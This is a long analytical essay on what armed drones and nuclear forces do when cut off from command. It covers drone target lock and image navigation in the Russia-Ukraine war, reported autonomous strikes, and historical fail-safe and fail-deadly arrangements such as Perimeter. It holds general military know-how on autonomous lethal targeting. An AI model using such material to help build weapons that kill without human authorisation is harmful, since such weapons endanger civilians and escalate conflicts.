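The other part of his reply is the degraded-mode floor, which leaves a weapon with lesser permissions, such as tracking a target or relaying data. In the model, a jammed mission then keeps part of its value. If it keeps half, the loss from holding with 80% jamming falls from 8 to 4, the same as the loss from continuing with 20% jamming. The enemy also gains less from each mission it jams, so it may jam less.

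How much of its value a drone keeps depends on its type. A reconnaissance drone with a weapon attached can film enemy positions without a link and bring the recording home. While the enemy blocks its link, though, it can relay data only if it has another channel or can fly back into range. A small attack drone that carries only a warhead and is not built to return keeps almost none of its value.

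Jammers might be among the targets that Oktenli would let a weapon attack after losing contact, because the weapon can steer toward their transmissions, as the Harpy does with radars. If the enemy expected such weapons, running a jammer all day to maintain a sanctuary would be much more dangerous, though short bursts would leave less time to find the transmitter. The weapon's owner would still have to decide whether a strong radio signal is enough evidence for an attack, since a jammer may be on the roof of an apartment building.

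### Silence in a crisis

A crisis is stable when neither side sees an advantage in striking first. Lost-link defaults matter to crisis stability because jamming is a relatively mild way to resist a drone. It kills nobody directly, and it ends when someone switches off the transmitter.

If an enemy government knows that drones will attack when they lose contact, it may decide not to jam them. It might also have to leave their control station and communications satellites alone. But if it already expects a war, it may try to destroy the drones before they take off, because cutting their links would not stop them. If the drones instead hold fire when cut off, the enemy can stop them without killing anyone, but it can also disarm them more easily at the start of a real attack.

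CNAS thinks the United States and China already have a strong incentive to strike first. Missiles favor the navy that makes the first effective attack, and both militaries are likely to focus on paralyzing the other's command and control. Drones that continue their missions by default when they lose contact would probably strengthen that incentive, but this is an argument from incentives that no crisis has tested.

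Leys imagined American robots in South Korea that would strike North Korean targets if enough North Korean troops crossed the border. The robots would deliberately cut all communication with American commanders at the moment they decided to strike, so that South Korea could be confident Washington would not call them off. Leys warned that a computer glitch or a large military exercise could trigger the robots and start a war that might otherwise have been avoided.

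Automated nuclear retaliation poses the same conflict between making a threat believable and keeping control over it, which War on the Rocks describes as a tradeoff between chance and control. Nearly all scholars see a substantial risk in removing people from the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025).

A country in a crisis must also offer credible assurances that the fighting will stop if the other side backs down. In another of Leys's scenarios, the United States sends autonomous submersibles into the South China Sea with orders to sink any Chinese warship they meet. The two countries then destroy much of each other's communications. Two weeks later they agree to a ceasefire, but word of it does not reach one of the submersibles, which sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they cannot recall the rest, and China breaks off the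 negotiations. An enemy that attacks communications can cut off the order that would have protected its own ships, as China helped to do here. A ten-day lease would have ended the submersibles' permission to attack before the ceasefire began.

Uncertainty about a machine's behavior might sometimes help leaders who want to avoid a war. Leys also argued that they could accept a claim that a weapon had malfunctioned as a face-saving reason not to retaliate, but that they might hold its owner responsible anyway. A government that had publicly set its weapons to attack when cut off would find it harder to call such an attack an accident.

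All of these are invented scenarios. Wargames provide slightly better evidence because the players have to react to one another. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) reported that players changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to signal resolve, and that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. A player could use a lost-link default as a signal in the same way, but the report's findings do not cover lost links.

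For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. A similar game could give the same force each default in turn and let the opposing player decide when to jam. This would test the enemy's response in the model. No published wargame appears to have done this.

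CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop exercise on rules for uncrewed systems, set in a future crisis over the Philippines. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reported that participants favored adopting safety rules even if China refused to. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who wrote the CNAS report, said the United States would probably give up little by doing so, because it would likely program its systems to follow such rules anyway.

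He proposed, among other measures, that both sides avoid blinding uncrewed systems' control and communication links. If both sides complied, fewer drones would fall back on their defaults in peacetime encounters. But either side could suspend the rules at any time. CNAS's *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) also acknowledged that exercises suggest such measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis.

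## Terminal guidance against jamming in the Russia-Ukraine war

In Ukraine, both armies use drones that can finish an attack on a previously chosen target after the link fails. This form of terminal guidance, called target lock, spread because pilots often lost contact with their drones in the seconds before impact.

### The last seconds of an attack

Many of these drones are first-person view (FPV) drones. The pilot watches live video from a camera on board and steers the drone into the target, where its warhead explodes. As the drone descends, trees, buildings and hills can come between it and the pilot's antenna. It may also be approaching a jammer that protects the target.

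Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, described target lock to Business Insider in August 2026. According to his account, as relayed in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, the operator identifies the target by eye, selects it and marks it for the guidance software, which then tracks it and steers the drone toward it. If Russian jamming cuts the satellite navigation, the video or the command link, the drone continues toward the marked target.

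WhoWhatWhy, an American news site, described a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. An old Lada with protective metal nets drove up and down a road near Kyiv while an operator flew a small drone toward it. An employee suggested trying a steep dive from 200 meters. When the operator locked onto the car, a green marker on the screen turned red and the drone took over.

Suppose a drone flying at 30 meters a second is 200 meters from its target when the operator locks on. The link fails at 120 meters. The operator needs 1.5 seconds to notice a reason to stop and act on it.

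| Time before impact | What happens | Can anyone still stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 seconds | The operator marks the target | Yes, if the software accepts an order to release the lock |
| 5.5 seconds | The operator has just enough time left to react | Yes, but only if the reason to stop is already visible |
| 4 seconds | The link fails | No |
| 0 seconds | The drone hits | No |

Nobody can call off the attack in the last four seconds. Because the operator needs time to react, even a bus that appears on the screen five seconds before impact appears too late for the operator to stop the attack. The operator has just over a second after the lock in which a change of mind can have any effect, so marking the target is nearly the final decision.

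The short time is also the best argument for target lock. At the cancellation rate assumed earlier, 5% of pending strikes an hour, the chance that a commander would want to cancel during those 6.7 seconds is about one in 10,000. But a person can walk into the drone's path within four seconds, and the software may not keep following the right object. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a study by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, describes combat footage from January 2024. In the footage, a Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, locked onto an armored vehicle, then turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

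### Ukrainian drones and Operation Spiderweb

Target lock depends on machine vision, software that stores what a target looks like and finds it in later images. ISW dates both countries' growing interest in machine vision to at least mid-2023. Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a news report, said that Ukraine had rolled out dozens of such systems and installed some in thousands of drones. Ukraine's stated position was that a person must make any decision to strike.

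Some companies sell target lock as an add-on, such as The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module, which fits several models of drone. Others build it into the drone, as F-Drones does with its LITAVR. Ukraine's defense ministry has praised the LITAVR's terminal guidance. After an operator chooses a target, the guidance follows it until impact, according to 24 Канал.

Some evidence that these functions work in combat comes from Russian forces, who intercepted the video feed of a Ukrainian FPV drone. Euromaidan Press reported that the feed showed the drone locking on and continuing after it lost its signal. CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* described a strike on a Russian vehicle by a drone launched about 20 kilometers away. The link was unreliable, but the drone stayed locked on and dived onto the vehicle. These individual cases show that the method can work, but armies and companies are more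 likely to publicize hits than misses.

It is harder to establish what the software does on longer-range drones. The Hornet, made by Perennial Autonomy, attacks Russian supply convoys well behind the front. Zhluktenko named it as a drone with target lock, which would mean that an operator marks the target. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reported that the Hornet could apparently pilot itself over occupied territory and identify targets automatically, but that AI's role in the decision to strike was very difficult to determine. The manufacturer declined to comment on the piloting system.

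President Zelensky said Ukraine's strikes beyond 20 kilometers quadrupled between February and April 2026. That figure covers many kinds of drone, and Ukraine may have launched more of them, so it does not measure how well the guidance software works.

The best-known attack by drones that had lost contact is Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025. Ukraine smuggled drones in trucks close to Russian air bases and attacked the aircraft parked there. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a Ukrainian news report, repeated Kyiv's figure of 41 aircraft hit. Kyiv also said that some of the drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets.

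This account comes from the country that carried out the attack, and it does not establish how many of the 41 aircraft were hit by drones that had no contact with a pilot. Pilots may have controlled the other drones throughout. The account also describes looser human control over the choice of target than target lock provides. If a warhead activates when software detects an aircraft, an operator may not have marked that particular aircraft, although planners had chosen the base and the kind of target. Parked military aircraft are also unusually easy for software to target, because they are distinctive, stationary and inside a guarded military site.

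### Russian drones that navigate by image

Russia introduced machine vision on the Lancet in mid to late 2023. In May 2025 the developers of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, announced its serial production. They said an operator chooses the target and the drone can then strike it without satellite navigation or contact with the pilot. ISW's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (2025) assessed that in May Russia had increased its battlefield use of drones with machine vision.

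In 2026 Russia began putting the same kind of software on its long-range drones, but for navigation. Like the KrattWorks drone, these drones find their position by comparing the camera view with stored pictures of the terrain. UA.News reported this in October in *Russia has equipped the Geran-4 and Geran-5 with electronic warfare-resistant navigation systems*, citing Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser on defense technology. He said Russia had already used the method on its Molniya, V2U and Lancet drones, and that ordinary Google satellite pictures were good enough for basic navigation.

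Jamming satellite signals does not directly affect this method, but its accuracy is uncertain. Fakti.bg's *Flash* noted that Ukrainian military intelligence had also described the system, called Susanin, but that nobody had published its performance in cloud or over changed terrain. 24 Канал's *"Герань-5" научилась летать без GPS* said it was unconfirmed whether Susanin was the same product as the system on a newly modified Geran-5.

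Navigating by image helps a drone reach a fixed place that planners chose before launch, even if nobody can contact it on the way, but does not help it follow a moving truck. The Geran-5 has a reported range of about 1,000 kilometers and a claimed cruising speed of 450 to 600 kilometers an hour, so its longest flights would take roughly 100 to 130 minutes. At the same cancellation rate, there is an 8–11% chance that commanders would want to cancel during such a flight. For an FPV with target lock, the comparable period lasts seconds.

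The Geran-5 may be in contact for part of its flight. Ukrainian specialists who examined one found a radio modem for a mesh network, in which each drone can relay messages for the others. *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes Russian long-range attack drones that carry cameras and use mesh networks to strike precisely in Kyiv. Russia is making its drones less dependent on outside signals while also giving its operators new ways to reach them.

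### How often the drones hit

In 2024 an official at Brave1, a Ukrainian government program for defense technology, told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets 30–50% of the time. He predicted that AI could raise this to about 80%. The 80% was a forecast, although people often quote the two figures as a before and after.

CSIS gives success rates that are further apart, 10–20% without autonomous navigation and 70–80% with it. At those rates, an army needs five to ten drones for each success without the software and fewer than two with it. The sources' rates without the software differ, perhaps because hit rates vary so much with the pilot's skill, the target and the jamming.

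Other percentages in circulation look similar but measure different things.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 30–50% with a pilot, about 80% with AI | A Brave1 official, 2024 | FPV attacks that hit; the higher figure is a prediction |
| 10–20%, rising to 70–80% | CSIS, 2025 | Drone strikes that succeed without and with autonomous navigation |
| Up to 95% | Ukraine's defense ministry, in an August 2026 report | How much of the process of intercepting a drone software can carry out |
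| Around 80% | Some Ukrainian air defense units, October 2026 | Russian jet-powered drones that the units intercept |

The 95% figure that 24 Канал reported means that an operator picks the target and software does nearly everything else. It does not measure how often the interceptor hits. The interception rate comes from Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) and concerns defense against drones, not strikes on the ground.

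No published trial appears to have compared the same drones with and without target lock, against the same targets and under the same jamming. Without such a trial, the apparent benefit of target lock depends heavily on which flights are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and jamming stops 40 of them before they get near a target. The other 60 lock on, and 48 of them hit. A manufacturer that counts only attacks with a lock can report a hit rate of 80%, while a commander who counts all launches gets 48%. If half of the 60 would have hit without the software, it raised the hit rate per launch from 30% to 48%.

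The head of a Ukrainian drone company said in 2024 that Russia's jammers stood along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard to keep contact with drones from launch. Another Ukrainian manufacturer, who had tested machine vision for almost two years, told an interviewer in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw". He said it normally worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances, but crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target to use it. He added that FPV cameras could not recognize targets 500 meters away and that the drones had trouble following moving ones. Both accounts come from manufacturers, but the second is more credible than most such accounts because he was describing the weaknesses of his own kind of product.

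In June 2025, ISW concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet used drones with AI and machine learning on the battlefield at scale. ISW did not regard drones with machine vision as fully AI-enabled, because they still relied on people to distinguish targets, so its conclusion does not necessarily contradict the reports of thousands of drones with target lock. It described both countries as steadily adding such limited functions.

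Trench Art, a newsletter about the war, reported in 2026 that AI targeting had spread to FPVs on a large scale from 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. It said the technology had "largely solved" the problem of jamming that cuts a drone's link to its operator. That is a journalist's judgment rather than a measurement, and the continuing growth of cable-controlled drones suggests that many units still want another solution.

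Even an accurate hit rate would count a strike as a success whenever the drone reached the marked target, including when the target had started to surrender or the commander had changed his mind. To judge target lock as a default, an army would also need to record how often the operator would have stopped the attack if the link had held.

### Cables instead of software

Drones controlled through a fiber-optic cable have no radio link to jam. According to International Policy Digest, Russia first fielded them in 2024 and Ukraine then adopted them. ISW reported that both armies scaled them up after having trouble with machine vision. The cable was simple and already worked, but the machine-vision software was not ready.

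Vivdych (2026) reported in September, in *20% to 70%*, that fiber-optic drones had risen from about a fifth to 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, and the figure doesn't measure how often the drones hit their targets. Still, it is strong evidence against the idea that jamming forces an army to let software control the end of an attack.

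A cable preserves the operator's ability to call off the attack. In the example above, the radio operator could not respond to anything that appeared in the last 5.5 seconds. With an unbroken cable and the same reaction time, the operator could still turn the drone away if a reason to do so appeared as late as 1.5 seconds before impact. The cable's better picture may also help him choose the right target.

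Cables can break, they reduce the payload, and their length limits how far the drone can fly. In June 2025, Beskrestnov shared footage that reportedly showed a Chinese-made spool holding 50 kilometers of fiber. That length would cover many targets near the front, but Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* cited a Bloomberg report that Ukrainian drones with AI could hit command posts and depots up to 150 kilometers behind the front.

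The other main reason for automation is a shortage of people, which fiber does not address. Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian company, told Business Insider that autonomous functions would let one operator control several drones at once. That matters to Ukraine because its army is smaller than Russia's. An operator who steers a drone by cable all the way to its target cannot control others at the same time, so pressure for more autonomy would continue even if jamming stopped.

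### Starlink and the company that can cut the link

Operators can use satellite internet to control drones when targets are beyond the reach of a cable. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes the Zozulia, a heavy one-way attack drone that operators can fly from a control room anywhere in Ukraine, which keeps them away from the front. The satellite link is also harder to jam from the roadside because the antenna points at the sky.

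The Hornet communicates through Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX. Its antenna can lose the satellite signal in a dive or a sharp turn, and target lock guides the drone while the connection is down.

Using Starlink also lets SpaceX cut the link. Russian developers began putting Starlink terminals on drones at scale, which helped Russia intensify its attacks on Ukrainian supply routes in January 2026. On February 1, SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine. ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* assessed that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to strike those routes.

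Ukraine depends on American services too. In October 2026, Euronews reported that recent restrictions on US satellite services had exposed this dependence.

A jammer affects the drones within its range, but a satellite provider could disconnect an entire fleet at once. Every drone would then follow its default for a lost link. If that default were to hold fire, a company or a foreign government could halt all the attacks, and if it were to continue, nobody could recall the drones. Planners who estimate the risk of a lost link by considering one drone at a time would underestimate this danger.

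### The Chasiv Yar claim

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the Ukrainian developer who founded Aero Center, claimed that ten drones killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in 2024 without human input. He made the claim at a Ukrainian embassy press event, and New Scientist reported it in June 2026. According to Glavcom's summary of that report, the quadcopters flew three to five kilometers in about ten minutes, then switched to "Terminator mode" and searched a defined stretch of the front. Their operators had no video and could not intervene. Kokhanovskyy said the drones would destroy whatever they found there.

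The evidence is thin. No recording of the attacks exists. Soldiers later sent piloted drones to inspect the area and concluded that the ten drones had killed several people and destroyed a truck. On an active front, artillery or other drones could have caused this damage instead. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* reports that Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but did not oversee the test. He named only "a couple of soldiers" and a truck among the targets, so it is unclear what the rest of the ten drones attacked.

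He also had a commercial interest in the story. He said the government was discussing with defense companies whether to relax its restrictions on autonomy, and a successful test would help the companies' case. But he presented it as a single test and said Ukraine had never used the method more widely, while a developer who wanted only to advertise might have claimed more. The account is plausible but does not establish that the drones killed anyone.

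Kokhanovskyy said the defense ministry's ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack had prevented wider use. Others at the press event described the government's position more precisely, saying it requires a person to take part in identifying and confirming the target. An operator who marks a truck has done this, so target lock meets the requirement even though software steers the drone in the final stage. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose drone regiment had no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit does not use drones that choose and strike targets without an operator.

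If no person had marked a target, a drone with only target lock would have nothing to attack, while a drone in Terminator mode would attack whatever its software recognized as a target. Under American policy, the drone in Terminator mode would count as autonomous even if its search area were small. Either drone may be out of contact when it strikes, so losing contact does not distinguish the two functions.

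The boundary is less clear when operators leave part of the choice to software. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described an operator guiding a drone to a target area, where it searches for and identifies the target itself if contact is lost. He thought operators would remain necessary, and warned that on a 200-kilometer flight without contact, a system error could lead the drone to threaten friendly forces or civilians. Iryna Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian weapons company Fire Point, said in the same article that her company compares camera images with maps for the final correction, but that a human should make the final decision.

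In 2025, a Ukrainian expert on electronic warfare reported that Russia was using a drone that selected its own targets and needed no operator to authorize the final strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day in test groups of two to six. In August 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that an autonomous drone had killed three people in July. Experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

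The physical evidence for this case is better than for Chasiv Yar. Katola (2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators recovered readable object-recognition software from the wreckage. Such software can show what a drone was able to recognize. Establishing that the drone chose this target alone also requires evidence that no operator was directing it at the time, such as a flight record or proof that it carried no working link.

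| Attack | Who chose the target | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FPV with target lock | An operator, shortly before impact | Combat video, operators' accounts and tests |
| Spiderweb drones that lost their signal | Planners chose the bases and the kind of target; software may have chosen the aircraft | Ukraine's own account |
| Chasiv Yar test, 2024 | Software, within a set area | One developer's account and a later inspection |
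| Russian drone, July 2026 | Software, according to experts | Recovered wreckage and software |

A drone that already has a camera and a computer may need only a software change to go from locking onto a target a person has chosen to choosing targets itself. Small Wars Journal warned that such updates could spread across units faster than American doctrine or formal rules could adapt. To build Ukraine's ban into the drone itself, engineers would have to make its permission to attack depend on a person having marked the target.

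## Nuclear forces cut off from command

Decades before anyone armed a drone, governments had to decide what nuclear forces should do if they lost contact with command. Some chose to have them hold fire, some prepared for retaliation without orders, and the United States did both at the same time.

### The always/never dilemma

A government wants its nuclear weapons to work whenever it orders their use, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem (Narang 2020). Many measures serve one demand at the expense of the other. If ten officers hold launch keys instead of two, an attack is less likely to kill everyone who could carry out an order, but more people could launch without an order.

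While leaders can reach their forces, a crew can follow both rules by firing when it gets a valid order and waiting when it doesn't. When contact is lost, the rules conflict. Suppose a submarine crew has heard nothing from its government for a week and can't tell whether the capital has been destroyed or a technical fault has silenced the transmitters. If the capital is in ruins and its leaders would have wanted retaliation, waiting breaks the "always" rule. If the cause is a technical fault, firing breaks the "never" rule.

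A fail-safe arrangement favors "never", while a fail-deadly one, in which loss of command leads to or permits the weapon's use, favors "always". Narang also distinguishes assertive systems, in which leaders keep the decision, from delegative ones, in which they pass it down. Some countries may move from one to the other during a crisis. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argued that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely even if neither side crosses a red line.

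### Bombers that turned back without an order

During the Suez crisis of 1956, George McFarland watched a map in a control room of Strategic Air Command, which ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers. Symbols moved across it as one group of bombers after another became ready to take off. Maloney (2026) quotes him comparing the sight to "a hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back". Bombers on the ground were also an obvious target, so commanders might lose them while waiting to confirm a warning. Sending them to attack at once might start a war over a false alarm.

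In 1958 the Air Force chief of staff described a procedure called "Fail Safe" in *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, later published by the U.S. State Department. Commanders would launch the bombers on warning, and the crews would fly to a set point on the route. A crew that had not received the "go" word by then would return to base. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* added that a crew ordered to attack still had to check the order with its base.

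According to Burr's *Launch on Warning* (2001), President Eisenhower approved a system called "Positive Control" in 1958, in which bombers would circle near the Arctic until they received orders to attack or go home. Jamming the radio or destroying headquarters before the attack order got through would stop the attack.

In Air Force tests, 95% of the aircraft received the "go" word, so under this default one bomber in 20 would have turned back from an attack that its leaders had ordered. The memorandum does not mention testing under a nuclear attack on the transmitters, which could have caused a much larger share of the bombers to turn back.

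The memorandum's further claim that the bombers could take off on a false alarm "without the slightest risk" was too optimistic, because a locked weapon is still dangerous if the vehicle carrying it crashes. Nuclear-armed B-52s on airborne alert crashed near Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968, scattering radioactive material.

In a 1958 airborne alert exercise called Head Start, crews received frequent radio messages that required no reply, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Much like a heartbeat signal, these messages showed crews that their radios were working. Crews still needed a different message before they could attack, even if the link worked perfectly.

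Missiles, unlike bombers, could not be recalled after launch. In 1960 the planning board of the National Security Council, which advises the president, thought it questionable whether the United States would ever launch missiles on a warning alone. A false alarm that Burr dates to 1980 shows the risk. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, received a call at night reporting that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. He was about to telephone President Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide, when he learned that other warning systems showed no attack. Someone had put a tape for a military exercise into a warning computer.

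### Locks that need a code

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. According to a U.S. Department of Defense manual, the right code enables the circuits that prepare the weapon to detonate. Someone with the bomb but not the code therefore cannot readily use it. The manual describes the lock only as a way to delay unauthorized use, so guards still matter if an enemy captures the weapon.

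In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered such locks for all American nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. Papers released with the order as *NSAM 160* list the possible aims, each technically harder than the last. The easiest was to stop a single psychotic individual, and a harder one was to keep American and allied forces from using the weapons without authority at times of high tension.

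These locks are fail-safe if the codes are kept far from the crew. If an attack destroys headquarters before anyone sends the code, the crew cannot use its weapon, even if it is sure its leaders would want it to. Storing the codes with the crew would solve that problem but remove much of the protection. A drone that stays locked until it receives an authenticated message has the same trade-off.

The lock controls how permission begins, not how long it lasts. Revoking it afterward still takes an order that reaches the crew.

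### Eisenhower's advance delegation

Bomber crews were under orders to turn back if they heard nothing, but Eisenhower also prepared for the possibility that nobody could reach him. In May 1957 he authorized certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency without a specific order. They included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, according to Burr (2001), *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. Eisenhower approved detailed instructions in late 1959, and Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept them largely unchanged.

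The National Security Archive describes three levels of permission:

- Senior commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting the president against threats such as incoming bombers, or submarines about to launch missiles, in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas.
- If Soviet forces attacked American forces abroad, a commander had to make every effort to consult the president that was "consistent with the preservation of his command". If he could not, he could strike the attacking forces, but not Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack.
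- If Soviet strategic forces attacked the United States and nobody could reach the president, the head of Strategic Air Command could order an attack on Soviet territory.

The Joint Chiefs' instructions to that command, published by the U.S. State Department as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, explained that the authority was needed because an attack might disrupt communications. It was therefore to last "only until it is possible to communicate with the President". This is the reverse of a lease, because the authority takes effect when contact fails and ends when contact returns.

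The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records Eisenhower's unease at a meeting in December 1958. He imagined an enemy submarine firing two torpedoes into an American aircraft carrier, and wondered whether the commander would decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. An official assured him that each commander would receive separate instructions that the president had approved. But Eisenhower had already pointed out that the possible situations were infinitely varied, so no set of instructions could cover them all.

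Eisenhower relied partly on the commanders who would read the instructions. According to Burr, only six or seven top commanders were to see them, and Eisenhower wanted a senior defense official to meet with those commanders and make sure they agreed on both the letter and the spirit of the instructions. Designers can program a drone with the letter of an order, but they have no comparable way to make sure it follows the spirit.

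Even with these safeguards, the delegation was broad. A commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if a conventional attack was overwhelming his forces. The arrangement stayed secret, and when it became an issue in the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. Unnamed sources quoted in a 1998 Los Angeles Times report, *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, said the arrangement outlasted the presidents who approved it, at least in part.

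### Britain's letters of last resort

Each of Britain's four nuclear-armed submarines carries an unopened letter from the prime minister, kept in a safe inside another safe, that tells the captain what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the British government. Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse* describes the letters as identical and handwritten. Pollock's *Instructions to a Trident Submarine Commander in Case of Nuclear Attack* quotes a 2002 book review that listed four reported options for the captain: put the submarine under American command, sail to Australia, destroy Moscow, or use his own judgment.

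First the captain has to establish that the government is gone. He can search the airwaves for broadcasts but cannot transmit a question, according to Peter Hennessy, the historian who has written most about these procedures (Arms Control Wonk, 2007). In Hennessy's account of the final check, printed in The Independent, the captain listens for *Today*, the morning news program on BBC Radio 4, and opens the letter if he has not heard it for a secret number of days.

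The program therefore serves as a heartbeat signal for the whole country, although it is an ordinary news program. It is a weak test on its own, because a broadcast can stop for peaceful reasons. Naval Gazing (2026) noted in July that the BBC had shut down Radio 4's long-wave service a few weeks earlier. A captain who relied on that signal alone would have started counting days of silence because of the broadcaster's decision. The author did not know what the navy uses now and guessed that it might be satellite internet.

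A submarine captain who loses contact with command can wait for days because the submarine is hidden and its missiles will work just as well next week. A drone can wait only as long as its spare battery lasts, which might be ten minutes.

Naval Gazing also reported that Keir Starmer's letters were about to be recalled and destroyed so that Andy Burnham could write his own. The instructions are therefore supposed to expire when the prime minister who wrote them leaves office. But nobody can replace a handwritten letter aboard a submerged submarine, so a boat on patrol presumably keeps its old orders until it returns.

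A launch requires several officers to cooperate, so the letter alone cannot cause one. According to Naval Gazing, other members of the crew would almost certainly interfere if they had seen neither proper orders nor confirmation that the letter was needed. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024) argues that the letters matter far less than their reputation suggests. They apply only after every other channel of command has failed.

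### Perimeter and its conditions

The Soviet Union built a more automatic system called Perimeter, nicknamed the Dead Hand. According to Podvig's *False alarms and incidents* (2025), launch orders in the early years of the Soviet missile force traveled over the military's general-purpose communication system. An attack that wrecked this network could have left working missiles in their silos with no order to launch.

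Perimeter used a command missile carrying a radio transmitter. The missile would take off from a hardened silo and transmit launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles as it flew. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) describes an apparent test on November 13, 1984, in which a missile took off from Kapustin Yar and an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan about 40 minutes later.

The best-known account of the conditions comes from Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces, who spoke to the journalist Nicholas Thompson. Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) and HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System* reproduce the sequence from Thompson's article:

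1. A high official had to switch the system on during a crisis. Until then it was semi-dormant.
2. The system checked seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs that a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil.
3. If it found them, it checked for working links to the General Staff's war room. If the links worked and there were no further signs of attack for some time, probably 15 minutes to an hour, the system assumed that living officials could order retaliation, and it shut down.
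4. If the links were dead, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

Loss of contact counted only when combined with the other evidence. A failed cable to Moscow would not have been enough by itself, nor would an earthquake while the cable still worked.

The last step left a decision to people who would be underground, with a checklist in front of them and every instrument indicating that their country had been destroyed. When Thompson (2009) asked Yarynich whether he would launch in that position, he replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

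### The dispute over the human crew

Other insiders described a system with no such decision. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, told American interviewers that a system then in place would launch all remaining missiles automatically. He said light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger the command rockets, with "no need for anyone to push a button" (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*). When the interviewers asked about earthquakes, he said the system was off and leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

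Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, contradicted Korobushin. He told the same research project that he and his staff had designed the sensor trigger, but that Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. According to Hines and colleagues, Surikov said the trigger was never built.

Rijmenants (2010), drawing on an interview with the Soviet official Vitalii Kataev, gives a version closer to Korobushin's, in which leaders release a mechanism that blocks firing and sensors then control the launch. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, describes three duty officers in the bunker. The journalist David Hoffman likewise writes in *The Dead Hand* that Perimeter kept a crew, unlike a fully automatic version that Soviet planners considered.

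Surikov's account deserves some weight because he gained no credit by reporting that his own work was rejected. Korobushin had held a more senior position in the missile forces, but the record of his interview is a summary from notes, and whoever took them could have missed a distinction between the proposed trigger and the finished system. The accounts fit together best if the command missiles and sensors existed but the missiles could not launch unless a crew acted. This is a reconstruction, and no published Soviet document settles the question.

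Sources also differ on whom Perimeter was meant to influence. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, revealed the system in the New York Times after Yarynich shared details with him. Yarynich thought it "utter stupidity" to keep Perimeter secret, according to West Hawaii Today (2012), because it could deter only an enemy who knew about it. But he and another Soviet insider, Zheleznyakov, also said it was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders, according to Thompson's article, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. By Korobushin's account, radar could confirm an attack only about 14 minutes before the first missile landed. A leader who trusted Perimeter to retaliate later did not have to launch in those minutes on a warning that might be false, and this was true whether or not the enemy knew about the system.

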